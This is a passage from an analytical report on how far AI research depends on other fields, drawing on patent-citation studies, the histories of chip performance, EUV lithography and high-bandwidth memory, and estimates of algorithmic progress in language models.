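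Even the higher figure doesn't make AI unusual. By 2022, NLP papers cited their own field about as much as papers in the 23 fields did on average. In the European patents in the last section, about 60 per cent of citations stayed within the same field, even with fields defined as narrowly as lasers. Inventors in general may therefore be more inward-looking than NLP researchers, though patents and papers are hard to compare.

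### Which patents are AI patents?

Patent offices in the United States and China have no official class that covers all AI patents, so studying what these patents cite first requires a way to identify them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied four published definitions of AI to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

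| Definition | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Its text contains a term from a list such as "machine learning" or "neural network" | 67,187 |
| Science citations | It cites at least one scientific paper classed as AI | 178,004 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | It has certain keywords, classification codes or combinations of them | 158,652 |
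| US patent office | A machine-learning program trained on examples labels it as AI | 595,047 |

The largest of the four counts of AI patents is almost nine times the smallest. Together the definitions cover 735,565 patents, but only 10,859 of these, less than 2 per cent, meet all four. In the last years of the data, growth slowed under the science and patent office definitions and sped up under the other two.

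Two of the definitions would also distort any measure of what AI patents cite. The science definition selects patents because they cite AI papers, so those patents will look dependent on AI research whether or not they are. The patent office's program uses a patent's citations as one of its inputs, and the office used citations to find some of its examples, which probably has a similar but weaker effect.

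Newer work still disagrees on how many patents are AI patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5 per cent of the patents the US patent office's program labels as AI are actually AI, and that the program finds only 37.5 per cent of all AI patents. They trained a language model for patents on the same labelled examples and reached 97.0 and 91.3 per cent. The examples were mostly clear cases, because the AI patents were chosen for fitting several classifications at once and the others were drawn at random. The new model may therefore do worse on borderline patents, which are the ones people disagree about.

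Fang and colleagues' program identified 659,504 AI patents granted by the American patent office from 2010 to 2023 and 651,629 granted by the Chinese one. By 2023, it classified about a fifth of all new patents in each country as AI. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) used a list that Stanford University's AI Index team built from keywords and classification codes. For the same years, it counts 80,371 AI patents by American applicants and 220,463 by Chinese ones.

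The two pairs of numbers measure slightly different things, because foreign companies also take out American patents, but that explains only part of the gap. The AI Index lists roughly 414,000 patents with known applicants worldwide, far fewer than Fang and colleagues find at the American office alone. The shorter list is much closer to the core of AI, while the longer one covers a large part of modern electronics and software.

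### What AI patents build on

None of these three studies reports what share of AI patents' citations goes outside AI. Hötte and colleagues studied which technologies cite AI patents. They applied the formula for Wahle's diversity index to broad classes of technology, leaving out citations within a class, and got 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the definition. Many kinds of invention therefore cite AI patents. Their index measures what AI contributes to other technologies, whereas leakage depends on what AI takes from them. The data Santarlasci and colleagues used have the same limitation, because they include only citations received.

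Fang and colleagues report the citations that AI patents make as ratios. To measure how strongly one group of patents draws on another, they take the share of the first group's outside citations that goes to the second and divide it by the second group's share of all patents outside the first. If semiconductor patents made up 10 per cent of the patents outside a group and received 30 per cent of its outside citations, the ratio would be 3. The calculation leaves out citations within the group, so it cannot give the share of a group's citations that go to its own patents.

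Their results are more informative about borrowing between countries. After adjusting for the number of patents available to cite, they found that Chinese AI patents rely on American patents more than Chinese non-AI patents do, while American AI patents rely on Chinese patents less than American non-AI patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-heavy methods, and smaller in hardware. Chinese inventors would therefore probably lose more if American inventors stopped publishing their AI work than American inventors would if Chinese inventors stopped publishing theirs.

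Companies' patents also draw heavily on inventions from outside the private sector. Fang and colleagues measure this with citation propensities for each type of patent owner, which add up to 1. For Chinese private firms, universities and state-owned companies together had 0.53, and other private firms had 0.47. For American companies, research institutions had 0.475. A rule that applied only to private AI companies would not restrict those sources. However, many of the cited patents are AI patents, so this is evidence of borrowing between organisations rather than between fields.

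The closest available figure for borrowing between fields comes from Malerba and colleagues' study of older European patents, in which about 35 per cent of citations in electronics went to a different field. It is a poor substitute because it leaves out software and counts citations from one kind of electronics to another as citations between fields. If the share for AI patents is similar, they cite other fields proportionally less than NLP papers do, but this comparison deserves little weight.

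The definition of AI also determines whether chips count as part of the field. Hardware is one of the eight categories in the patent office's definition, and it is one of the largest that Fang and colleagues kept. So when a patent on a neural network chip cites a patent on another such chip, the citation counts as one AI patent citing another. If the definition were limited to learning algorithms, the citing patent would not count as AI, and its citation would not be included.

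### What citations miss

Counting outside citations can overstate how much AI depends on other fields, because some of them come from applications of AI. An AI researcher who builds a program to detect depression will cite psychologists, and a car company that patents a steering system may cite work on brakes. Both are citing a field where they use AI, and that field's findings may do nothing to improve AI itself. Such applications are common. Wahle and colleagues suspect that they explain why NLP papers now cite more psychology, and in the data of Santarlasci and colleagues, makers of motor vehicles hold 16 per cent of the AI patents that belong to manufacturers. Longer lists of AI patents include more applications, so they make AI look more dependent on other fields.

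Examiners probably bias the estimate for patents the other way, making fields look more self-contained than they are. They choose most of the references in many patents, and their job is to find older inventions that resemble the new one, which are usually in the same field. An inventor who took an idea from biology could easily end up with a patent that cites only other computing patents.

Counts of citations from patents to other patents also leave out scientific papers. Hötte and colleagues note that about a third of the American patents granted in 2019 cite at least one scientific paper. A theorem in statistics cannot be patented, so if AI inventors learned it from a journal, a count limited to patents would miss that contribution. Such counts probably understate AI's dependence on mathematics and science more than its dependence on engineering.

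Secret work leaves no citations either. If a company keeps a better training method secret, it can base its next method on that one without citing anything. Most of these missing citations would be from AI work to other AI work, so their absence makes AI look more dependent on other fields than it is. The problem may be growing, because companies now do much of the leading research. According to Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, industrial laboratories were already overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research in 2019. Chip manufacturers also keep work secret, which makes AI look less dependent on other fields. But papers rarely cite manufacturing anyway, so for them the secrecy of AI laboratories probably matters more.

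Researchers also stop citing knowledge once everybody has it. Neural networks learn by a procedure that depends on the chain rule of calculus, but researchers don't cite a source for the chain rule. Wahle and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with newer work, because NLP researchers may cite an earlier NLP paper that cites the original work in another field, instead of citing the original. Suppose a field gives 3 per cent of its references to statistics and 40 per cent to machine learning, and machine learning gives 10 per cent of its own to statistics. Counting these indirect references adds 4 percentage points, which raises the field's link to statistics from 3 to 7 per cent.

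This understates how much AI owes to other fields, but that matters less for a restriction than it might seem, because leakage depends on *new* findings in those fields. The chain rule is essential to AI, but AI researchers could still use it if all research on calculus stopped, because it is already in textbooks. Much the same is true of the findings in a statistics paper from the 1970s. A field's share of citations includes both old knowledge, which no restriction can take back, and current research, so a field can have a large share while contributing almost nothing new.

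Knowledge from other fields also enters AI when researchers change fields. A physicist who takes a job in AI brings years of training that may never appear in a reference list, so reference lists again understate the contribution of other fields. Li and colleagues looked at how prolific AI authors changed topics and found that researchers moved in steadily from statistical physics, molecular biology, electrical engineering and signal processing. OpenAlex's labels may mislead here too, because some of the researchers labeled as physicists may already have been working on neural networks.

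The largest omission is the hardware that laboratories buy but seldom cite. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 AI-related articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, and found references marked as patents in only 746 of them (0.4 per cent). Citation habits may differ in other parts of AI, and the search missed any patent that the publisher had not marked. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for chip patents to make up a noticeable share of AI's references. Articles that do cite patents often cite them as background in the introduction, rather than as something the researchers used.

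How often AI papers cite a tool depends heavily on whether there is a paper about it. PyTorch, a free program for building neural networks, has a conference paper with 7,370 citations, which puts it among the five most cited machine learning papers in the data of Li, Jin and colleagues. When an AI researcher cites that paper, it counts as AI citing AI. The chips that PyTorch runs on usually have no such paper, and AI researchers are even less likely to cite the physics and materials science that made the chips possible, so the contribution of those fields to AI is close to zero in a citation count.

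## How much of AI's progress comes from better chips, and which fields produce them?

AI researchers rarely cite the chips they use, so performance figures are a better measure of what chips contribute than citations are. Better chips account for between a quarter and a half of the growth in computing power used for AI, depending on the counting method. The rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. Most of the science behind those chips came from researchers in other fields who were not trying to advance AI, and much of it is decades old.

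### How fast chips improve

The simplest measure is raw speed, the number of operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI takes this from manufacturers' specifications, which give a chip's peak speed. During AI training, chips usually run at 20 to 70 per cent of that peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data.

Chips also calculate faster with less precise numbers, because a number stored in 16 binary digits, or bits, takes up less room than one stored in 32. The speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and the 32-bit trend is similar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a faster rate of about 60 per cent a year since 2015, which apparently includes the gains from shorter numbers and from special circuits for AI.

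In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied AI supercomputers that ranked among the ten most powerful when they began operating. Between 2019 and 2025, performance per chip in these systems rose 1.6-fold a year, compared with about 1.3- to 1.4-fold for AI chips in general. Pilz and colleagues think this is because the owners of the biggest systems buy the newest chips.

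Speed alone can mislead, because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much gives a buyer nothing extra per dollar. The estimate that price-performance has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023 comes from dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by their total price:

performance per dollar = (sum of performance × units sold) / (sum of price × units sold)

Epoch AI defined the performance of 24 kinds of chip as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score for both. This stops a chip from looking better just because its maker quotes its speed for shorter numbers, but it also leaves out the benefit to developers whose programs can use shorter numbers.

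The 49 per cent annual rate is a trend fitted to only 12 quarters, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent. Older data suggest that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a slower rate of 32 per cent a year. But Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which again works out at 49 per cent a year. A fair summary is 30 to 50 per cent a year.

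Some of the improvement may not come from engineering, because a chip's price includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI used sale prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it used what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, at the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's older H100, and Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times. Part of the gap between the TPU and the GB300 is Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would rise without any technical advance.

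### Gains from chip-making and gains from AI research

Chips get faster when manufacturers fit more transistors on them and when designers arrange the transistors to suit a particular job. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) offers a rough way to separate these effects by comparing 47 chips used for AI with 1,948 other GPUs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, speed doubled about every 2.3 years in both groups, though the AI chips were faster than the typical GPU.

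Most of that shared progress came from making transistors smaller. The number of transistors on an AI chip doubled every 2.9 years. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, barely changed, and chip area grew only slightly before reaching 858 square millimetres, the most a modern lithography machine can print at once. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the increase in transistors explains about 2.3/2.9, or 80 per cent, of the growth in 32-bit speed.

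AI-specific gains come mainly from using numbers with fewer bits and from tensor cores. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers at once, and this kind of multiplication is most of the work in a neural network. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, tensor cores were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit numbers and 18 times with 4-bit numbers. The eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the ordinary rate.

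In Epoch AI's data, peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic rose about sevenfold between Nvidia's P100 of April 2016 and its Blackwell Ultra of August 2025, from 1.1 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. The best speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose about 119-fold, from 2.1 × 10¹³ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If the sevenfold gain is general progress, AI-specific circuits multiplied speed by a further 16. On a logarithmic scale, general progress then accounts for 42 per cent of the 16-bit improvement and AI-specific design for 58 per cent.

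That split gives AI-specific design too much credit. Tensor cores are also made of transistors, and adding them leaves less room for ordinary circuits, so 32-bit speed understates the gain that better manufacturing made possible. If manufacturing is credited with all the transistors added at the trend rate, it accounts for a ninefold gain over the same period, or 47 per cent of the total. These figures probably can't support anything more precise than a roughly even split.

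AI research contributed to the AI-specific half by showing that neural networks work well with low-precision numbers. Chip companies then built hardware that uses such numbers. A restriction on AI research could have slowed this part of chip progress. It would have less effect now, because AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. If so, future improvements will depend more on general progress in semiconductors, which a restriction on AI research wouldn't cover.

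### Better chips and more chips

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each grew for the largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Plausible range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
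| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms, like the growth shares in the first section, and add up to 101% because of rounding. The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2-fold yearly growth measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of the three factors. If chips had stopped getting faster while the other two factors kept growing, training compute would still have grown about 2.6-fold a year.

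These shares will probably change, since training runs can't keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI suggests that the trend towards longer runs could end after 2027. If it does, and the other rates stay the same, faster chips would account for 40 per cent of the growth and additional chips for 60 per cent.

Pilz and colleagues' data on supercomputers, which don't depend on the length of training runs, suggest that better chips play a slightly larger role. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold, so better chips account for about half of the growth. However, the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and companies don't disclose all their systems.

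Half also overstates what chip research contributed, because the faster chips cost more. The hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance by 1.9 shows that performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. By this measure, better technology accounted for about 30 per cent of the growth in performance, and higher spending accounted for the rest.

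Better chips may have supplied a larger share of compute growth since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar rose 1.49-fold a year, it supplied about 44 per cent of that growth. The estimate covers a short period in which most buyers moved to a new generation of chips, so the higher share may not last. Better chips account for a smaller share of overall AI progress than of compute growth, because algorithms also improve.

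### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print the finest features on today's chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography uses light to print circuits. Chipmakers coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and project a pattern onto it. They then wash away the softened areas and etch the silicon underneath. They repeat these steps dozens of times to make a chip.

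Finer circuits need light of shorter wavelengths, because light bends around objects smaller than its wavelength and blurs the pattern. When the Dutch company ASML began making lithography machines in 1984, the industry used light of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the technology (Hofman, 2022). Later machines used 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5.

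Producing that light is difficult. An EUV machine drops 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin a second through a chamber and hits each one with a laser twice. The first pulse flattens the bead, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma is about 40 times as hot as the sun's surface and gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026).

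The mirrors came from X-ray optics. Older X-ray mirrors worked only when the rays struck at a shallow angle, which made it hard to form a small, sharp image. Researchers in Russia in the 1970s, and later Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee, developed mirrors with many thin layers that could reflect these wavelengths head-on. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that American researchers studied such light for X-ray microscopes and telescopes from 1981, and did some of the earliest tests at a NASA space flight centre. The name "extreme ultraviolet" was inspired by astronomers' term for these wavelengths.

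Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, saw another use. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the international optics society SPIE, he read Underwood and Barbee's paper, tested the mirrors and focused images with them. When he presented the results in 1986, his audience doubted that he had made an image by bending X-rays. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed a similar method to the American government. Reviewers rejected it, arguing that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres.

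The light source in EUV machines came from plasma physics. The machines make their light by using powerful lasers to heat matter into an extremely hot plasma, as laser fusion does. By 1988, members of the laser-fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, had proposed the first complete EUV lithography system. Andrew Hawryluk, a Livermore researcher, recalled that a visiting professor had asked him whether his team's work had any practical use, and that he spent the Christmas holiday writing a 30-page answer. In the early 1990s Sandia, another national laboratory, and Bell Laboratories together demonstrated the first system with a laser-plasma source.

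The US government paid for much of this before the chip industry was ready to. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency estimated that it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography of all kinds between 1991 and 2005. The Department of Energy funded a national EUV programme from 1994 at three of its laboratories. Livermore worked on mirrors and optics, Sandia on the light source and the overall system, and Lawrence Berkeley on testing. Sandia already had the skills because it had long done microelectronics research for defence, according to its *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

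Budget cuts ended the government programme, and in 1997 a group of chip companies led by Intel took over the funding. The companies committed $250 million in return for access to more than 100 laboratory researchers and the rights to the resulting inventions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine* reports that industry paid the full cost of the research from 1997. Many experts still favoured other methods, and that year an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography.

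The technology moved to the Netherlands largely because of trade politics. American officials feared Japanese competition and would not let the companies license the technology to Nikon and Canon, the leading Japanese lithography firms. The officials let ASML join in 1999 after it promised to build a factory in the United States and buy 55 per cent of the parts for its future commercial machines from American suppliers. According to Works in Progress, nobody enforced these commitments. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines.

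The German optics company Zeiss worked with a German materials institute on the mirror coatings, and a Dutch plasma physics institute joined the programme. Other problems were chemical. For example, many materials release gas in a vacuum, which can contaminate the mirrors, so ASML had to change the materials it built the machine from and how it cleaned the parts.

Turning a prototype into a machine that factories could use took longer than the early science. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from an EUV wafer. ASML shipped prototypes to two research centres in 2006, but they were slow and often broke down. The main problem was the light source, which had to produce about 250 watts of EUV light for the machine to process 125 wafers an hour. ASML ran short of money and in 2012 sold 23 per cent of itself to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company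 that makes most advanced chips. ASML used some of the proceeds to buy Cymer, which made the light source.

ASML shipped its first production EUV machine in 2013, but the first products with EUV-made chips, Samsung smartphones, did not go on sale until 2019. Jos Benschop, who had led ASML's EUV work since 1997, admitted he had once promised volume production by 2006. By one estimate, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014.

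In the meantime, chipmakers improved the older technology by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpened the focus of 193-nanometre light, and by printing fine patterns in several passes. ASML estimates that a "7-nanometre" chip, an advanced generation of the late 2010s, needs 34 lithography steps with the older machines and 9 with EUV. Advanced chips can therefore be made without EUV, but the older method is slower, costs more and causes more defects.

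### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can only work on numbers it has fetched from memory, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch per second, doubled about every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in ten years but bandwidth only fivefold.

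High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the industry's main way to move data between memory and the processor faster. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack next to the processor, so that data has a short, wide path to travel. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

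Unlike EUV, HBM now depends heavily on demand from AI. The same three companies also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and they knew how to make memory chips well long before AI companies became large customers. In 2025, though, AI companies bought so much memory that it became more expensive for all those other products. When a company spends more on memory research because AI companies will buy the result, a restriction on AI would reduce that research too.

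Better memory and better links between chips also improve AI in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, so improvements in these probably explain part of the gap. If so, the 27 per cent share in the table understates the contribution of better hardware, at least to running models.

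### Time lags and who holds the knowledge

EUV took 33 years to go from Kinoshita's first images to a product in the shops. AI-specific changes can reach chips much faster. Influential papers on training neural networks with low-precision numbers came out in 2014 and 2015, and by 2017 Google and Nvidia were both selling or using chips with tensor cores for 16-bit numbers. Designing a chip takes years, so both companies had probably started before the papers came out, but the change still took a small fraction of the time EUV did.

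The two lags matter for how quickly a restriction would take effect. A ban on publishing methods for low-precision training could have affected chips within a few years, while a ban on new research in X-ray optics would probably have made no difference to AI chips for decades. By the same logic, most of the basic physics behind the AI chips of the next ten years is already in journals. The remaining work is mostly engineering, and stopping it would have a quicker effect. If ASML and its partners had given up on the light source in 2012, AI laboratories would not have had EUV-made chips in the early 2020s.

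EUV's history may make the lag between research and factory use look longer than it usually is. Water-immersion lithography reached factories much sooner because it reused the existing light source and lenses. Other methods never reached factories. Canon dropped X-ray lithography in 2001, and Nikon gave up its electron-beam method in 2005 after years of work. Nobody at the time could reliably tell which line of research would matter. *Key Takeaways Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a summary of VerWey's study published by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, judges that early attempts to protect EUV would have been premature and might have slowed the research.

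Scientists in Japan, Russia, the United States and Europe all contributed to EUV, and most published their results, but only a few companies now have the knowledge needed for production. ASML is the only company that sells the machines, and it makes only about 15 per cent of each one itself. It relies on some 5,000 suppliers, a few of which are hard to replace. Zeiss makes all the mirrors, and the German company TRUMPF makes the lasers. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design.

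Much of what these companies know isn't written down. ASML and TSMC engineers spent years in the same factories, adjusting the size of the tin drops and the timing of the laser until the machines could process 500 wafers a day for a month. A rival could read every EUV patent and still lack this experience. A determined country may be able to acquire some of it, however. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built its own prototype EUV machine, according to the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*. But ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to chips in phones.

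Governments can control chip production much more easily than published science because so few firms can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Some governments already control production through export rules on lithography machines.

Very little of this work had anything to do with AI. Astronomers wanted better telescopes, and fusion researchers wanted to study plasmas. Intel wanted to keep shrinking transistors and paid for EUV partly with profits from personal computers. Apple's demand for faster phone chips pushed TSMC to adopt it. AI developers later bought chips made with EUV. A restriction on AI in the 1990s or 2000s would have done almost nothing to stop EUV.

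That independence is weakening as AI becomes one of the chip industry's main customers. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, adjusted for inflation. Chip companies can spend some of that money on research, so a restriction that cut AI spending sharply could also slow general progress in chips. Chip designers have also begun using AI to arrange circuits and to write and check the code that describes them. Google has used machine learning to lay out parts of its own AI chips.

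## Where do better AI algorithms come from?

Effective compute grows through better algorithms as well as better chips. By the most common estimate, better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient every year. Researchers disagree about what that estimate measures, and on the strictest definition the gain is only about 9 per cent a year. AI took many of its basic tools from other fields, usually decades after people in those fields had developed them, but AI researchers invented the design behind most of the recent gains.

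### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold figure comes mainly from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They recorded how well each model predicted text and how much compute its developers had used, then estimated how much less compute later models needed to predict equally well. Their central estimate is that algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. Similar work on image recognition found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold yearly gain.

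The threefold estimate for language models covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The estimate therefore leaves out the gain from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this gain was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

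Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running finished models instead of the cost of training them. They counted the tokens (pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test, and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × score + *β*₂ × time

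The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the price of a given score falls. Among the best-value models, that price fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because competition pushed sellers to accept lower profits. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so no seller can charge much more than the running cost. They then divided by the yearly improvement in chips, which left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms. The rate varied widely with the score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year before these adjustments, and the price of the lowest scores only 1.7-fold.

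Some published figures are much higher because they include more. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, gives a figure of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its analysis follows the models that reached a given ability with the least training compute so far, and it includes gains made after pretraining. Developers who are catching up may also train on the output of larger models, and MIRI's figure would not count the compute behind those larger models.

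*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates, giving half the weight to the price study and a sixth to each of three estimates from training. The result is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Equal weights would give 2.2. Three of the four estimates are between 2.5 and 3.2. The fourth is 1.09 because it includes only gains that are equally large in small and large training runs.

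### Gains that grow with scale

That low figure comes from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach also led. His team trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and swapped newer components for older ones to see how much more compute the older versions needed. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

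The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger for harder performance targets. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend lines gives a 352-fold advantage at 2023 compute levels. In 2022, researchers corrected the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The gain from this correction also grows with scale, and was 3.7-fold at 2023 levels. The improvements that work equally well at any scale together gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

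These three factors multiply to roughly 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' data imply a total of 22,000, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Better training text may account for some of it. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). A small error in the slope of the trend lines would change the result a lot.

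If this picture is roughly right, the usual method can show algorithmic progress when nobody has improved the algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum essay revised in February 2026, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the runs got bigger, Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or 39 per cent a year. Anson Ho, the first author of the eight-month estimate, has since accepted this point.

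The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach's team imagined a series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each input. The efficiency of the series grows about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The sceptical essay estimates that improvements to the core learning method have totalled less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, leaving aside the Transformer and the 2022 correction. Its writer admits to having no experience of training language models and presents the numbers as impressions. The essay suggests that double counting may explain higher guesses from inside the industry, such as the fourfold a year that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave in 2025. For example, a company whose chips run at 60 per cent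 of their peak speed might buy more chips, which makes them harder to coordinate, and the figure might drop to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back to 60. Calling this a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms counts it twice, because the extra chips already appear as growth in compute.

Increases in scale inflate measures of algorithmic progress much less over short periods than over long ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the successor, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies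 measure their progress over such short periods. If so, their internal figures are less inflated than a comparison with 2012 would be, but few of those figures are public.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), from experience and without detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, trained models on many combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale,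 data supplied about two-thirds of the gain. Together, the two changes were equivalent to increasing compute 1.9-fold each year.

Patel and Han warn that these results may not carry over to large models, which can make use of poorer text. They also think research on model design shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because its main contribution was to make bigger training runs possible. Without this research, large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

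Data also plays a large role in the sceptical essay's example of nanochat, a small chatbot that anyone can train. It costs $73 to train and, on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions, matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. The writer guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving, better learning methods for 5, tuning to particular chips for 2.5 and better data for 8.

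Other fields also contribute to AI through better data, without being cited. AI companies pay specialists to write training material, and a chemist's worked answers can improve a model even if no AI researcher learns any chemistry. This is an ordinary purchase if the company pays the chemist the full value of the work, but a model learning from a chemistry textbook on the web is closer to a knowledge spillover.

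The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Least training compute for a given ability, including gains after pretraining | 2023–25 | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open-weight models at a given score, with hardware gains removed | 2024–25 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given text-prediction score | 2012–23 | 2.7× |
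| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, reconstructed from experiments at 2023 scale | 2012–23 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Better data and model recipes in small runs | 2019–25 | 1.9× |
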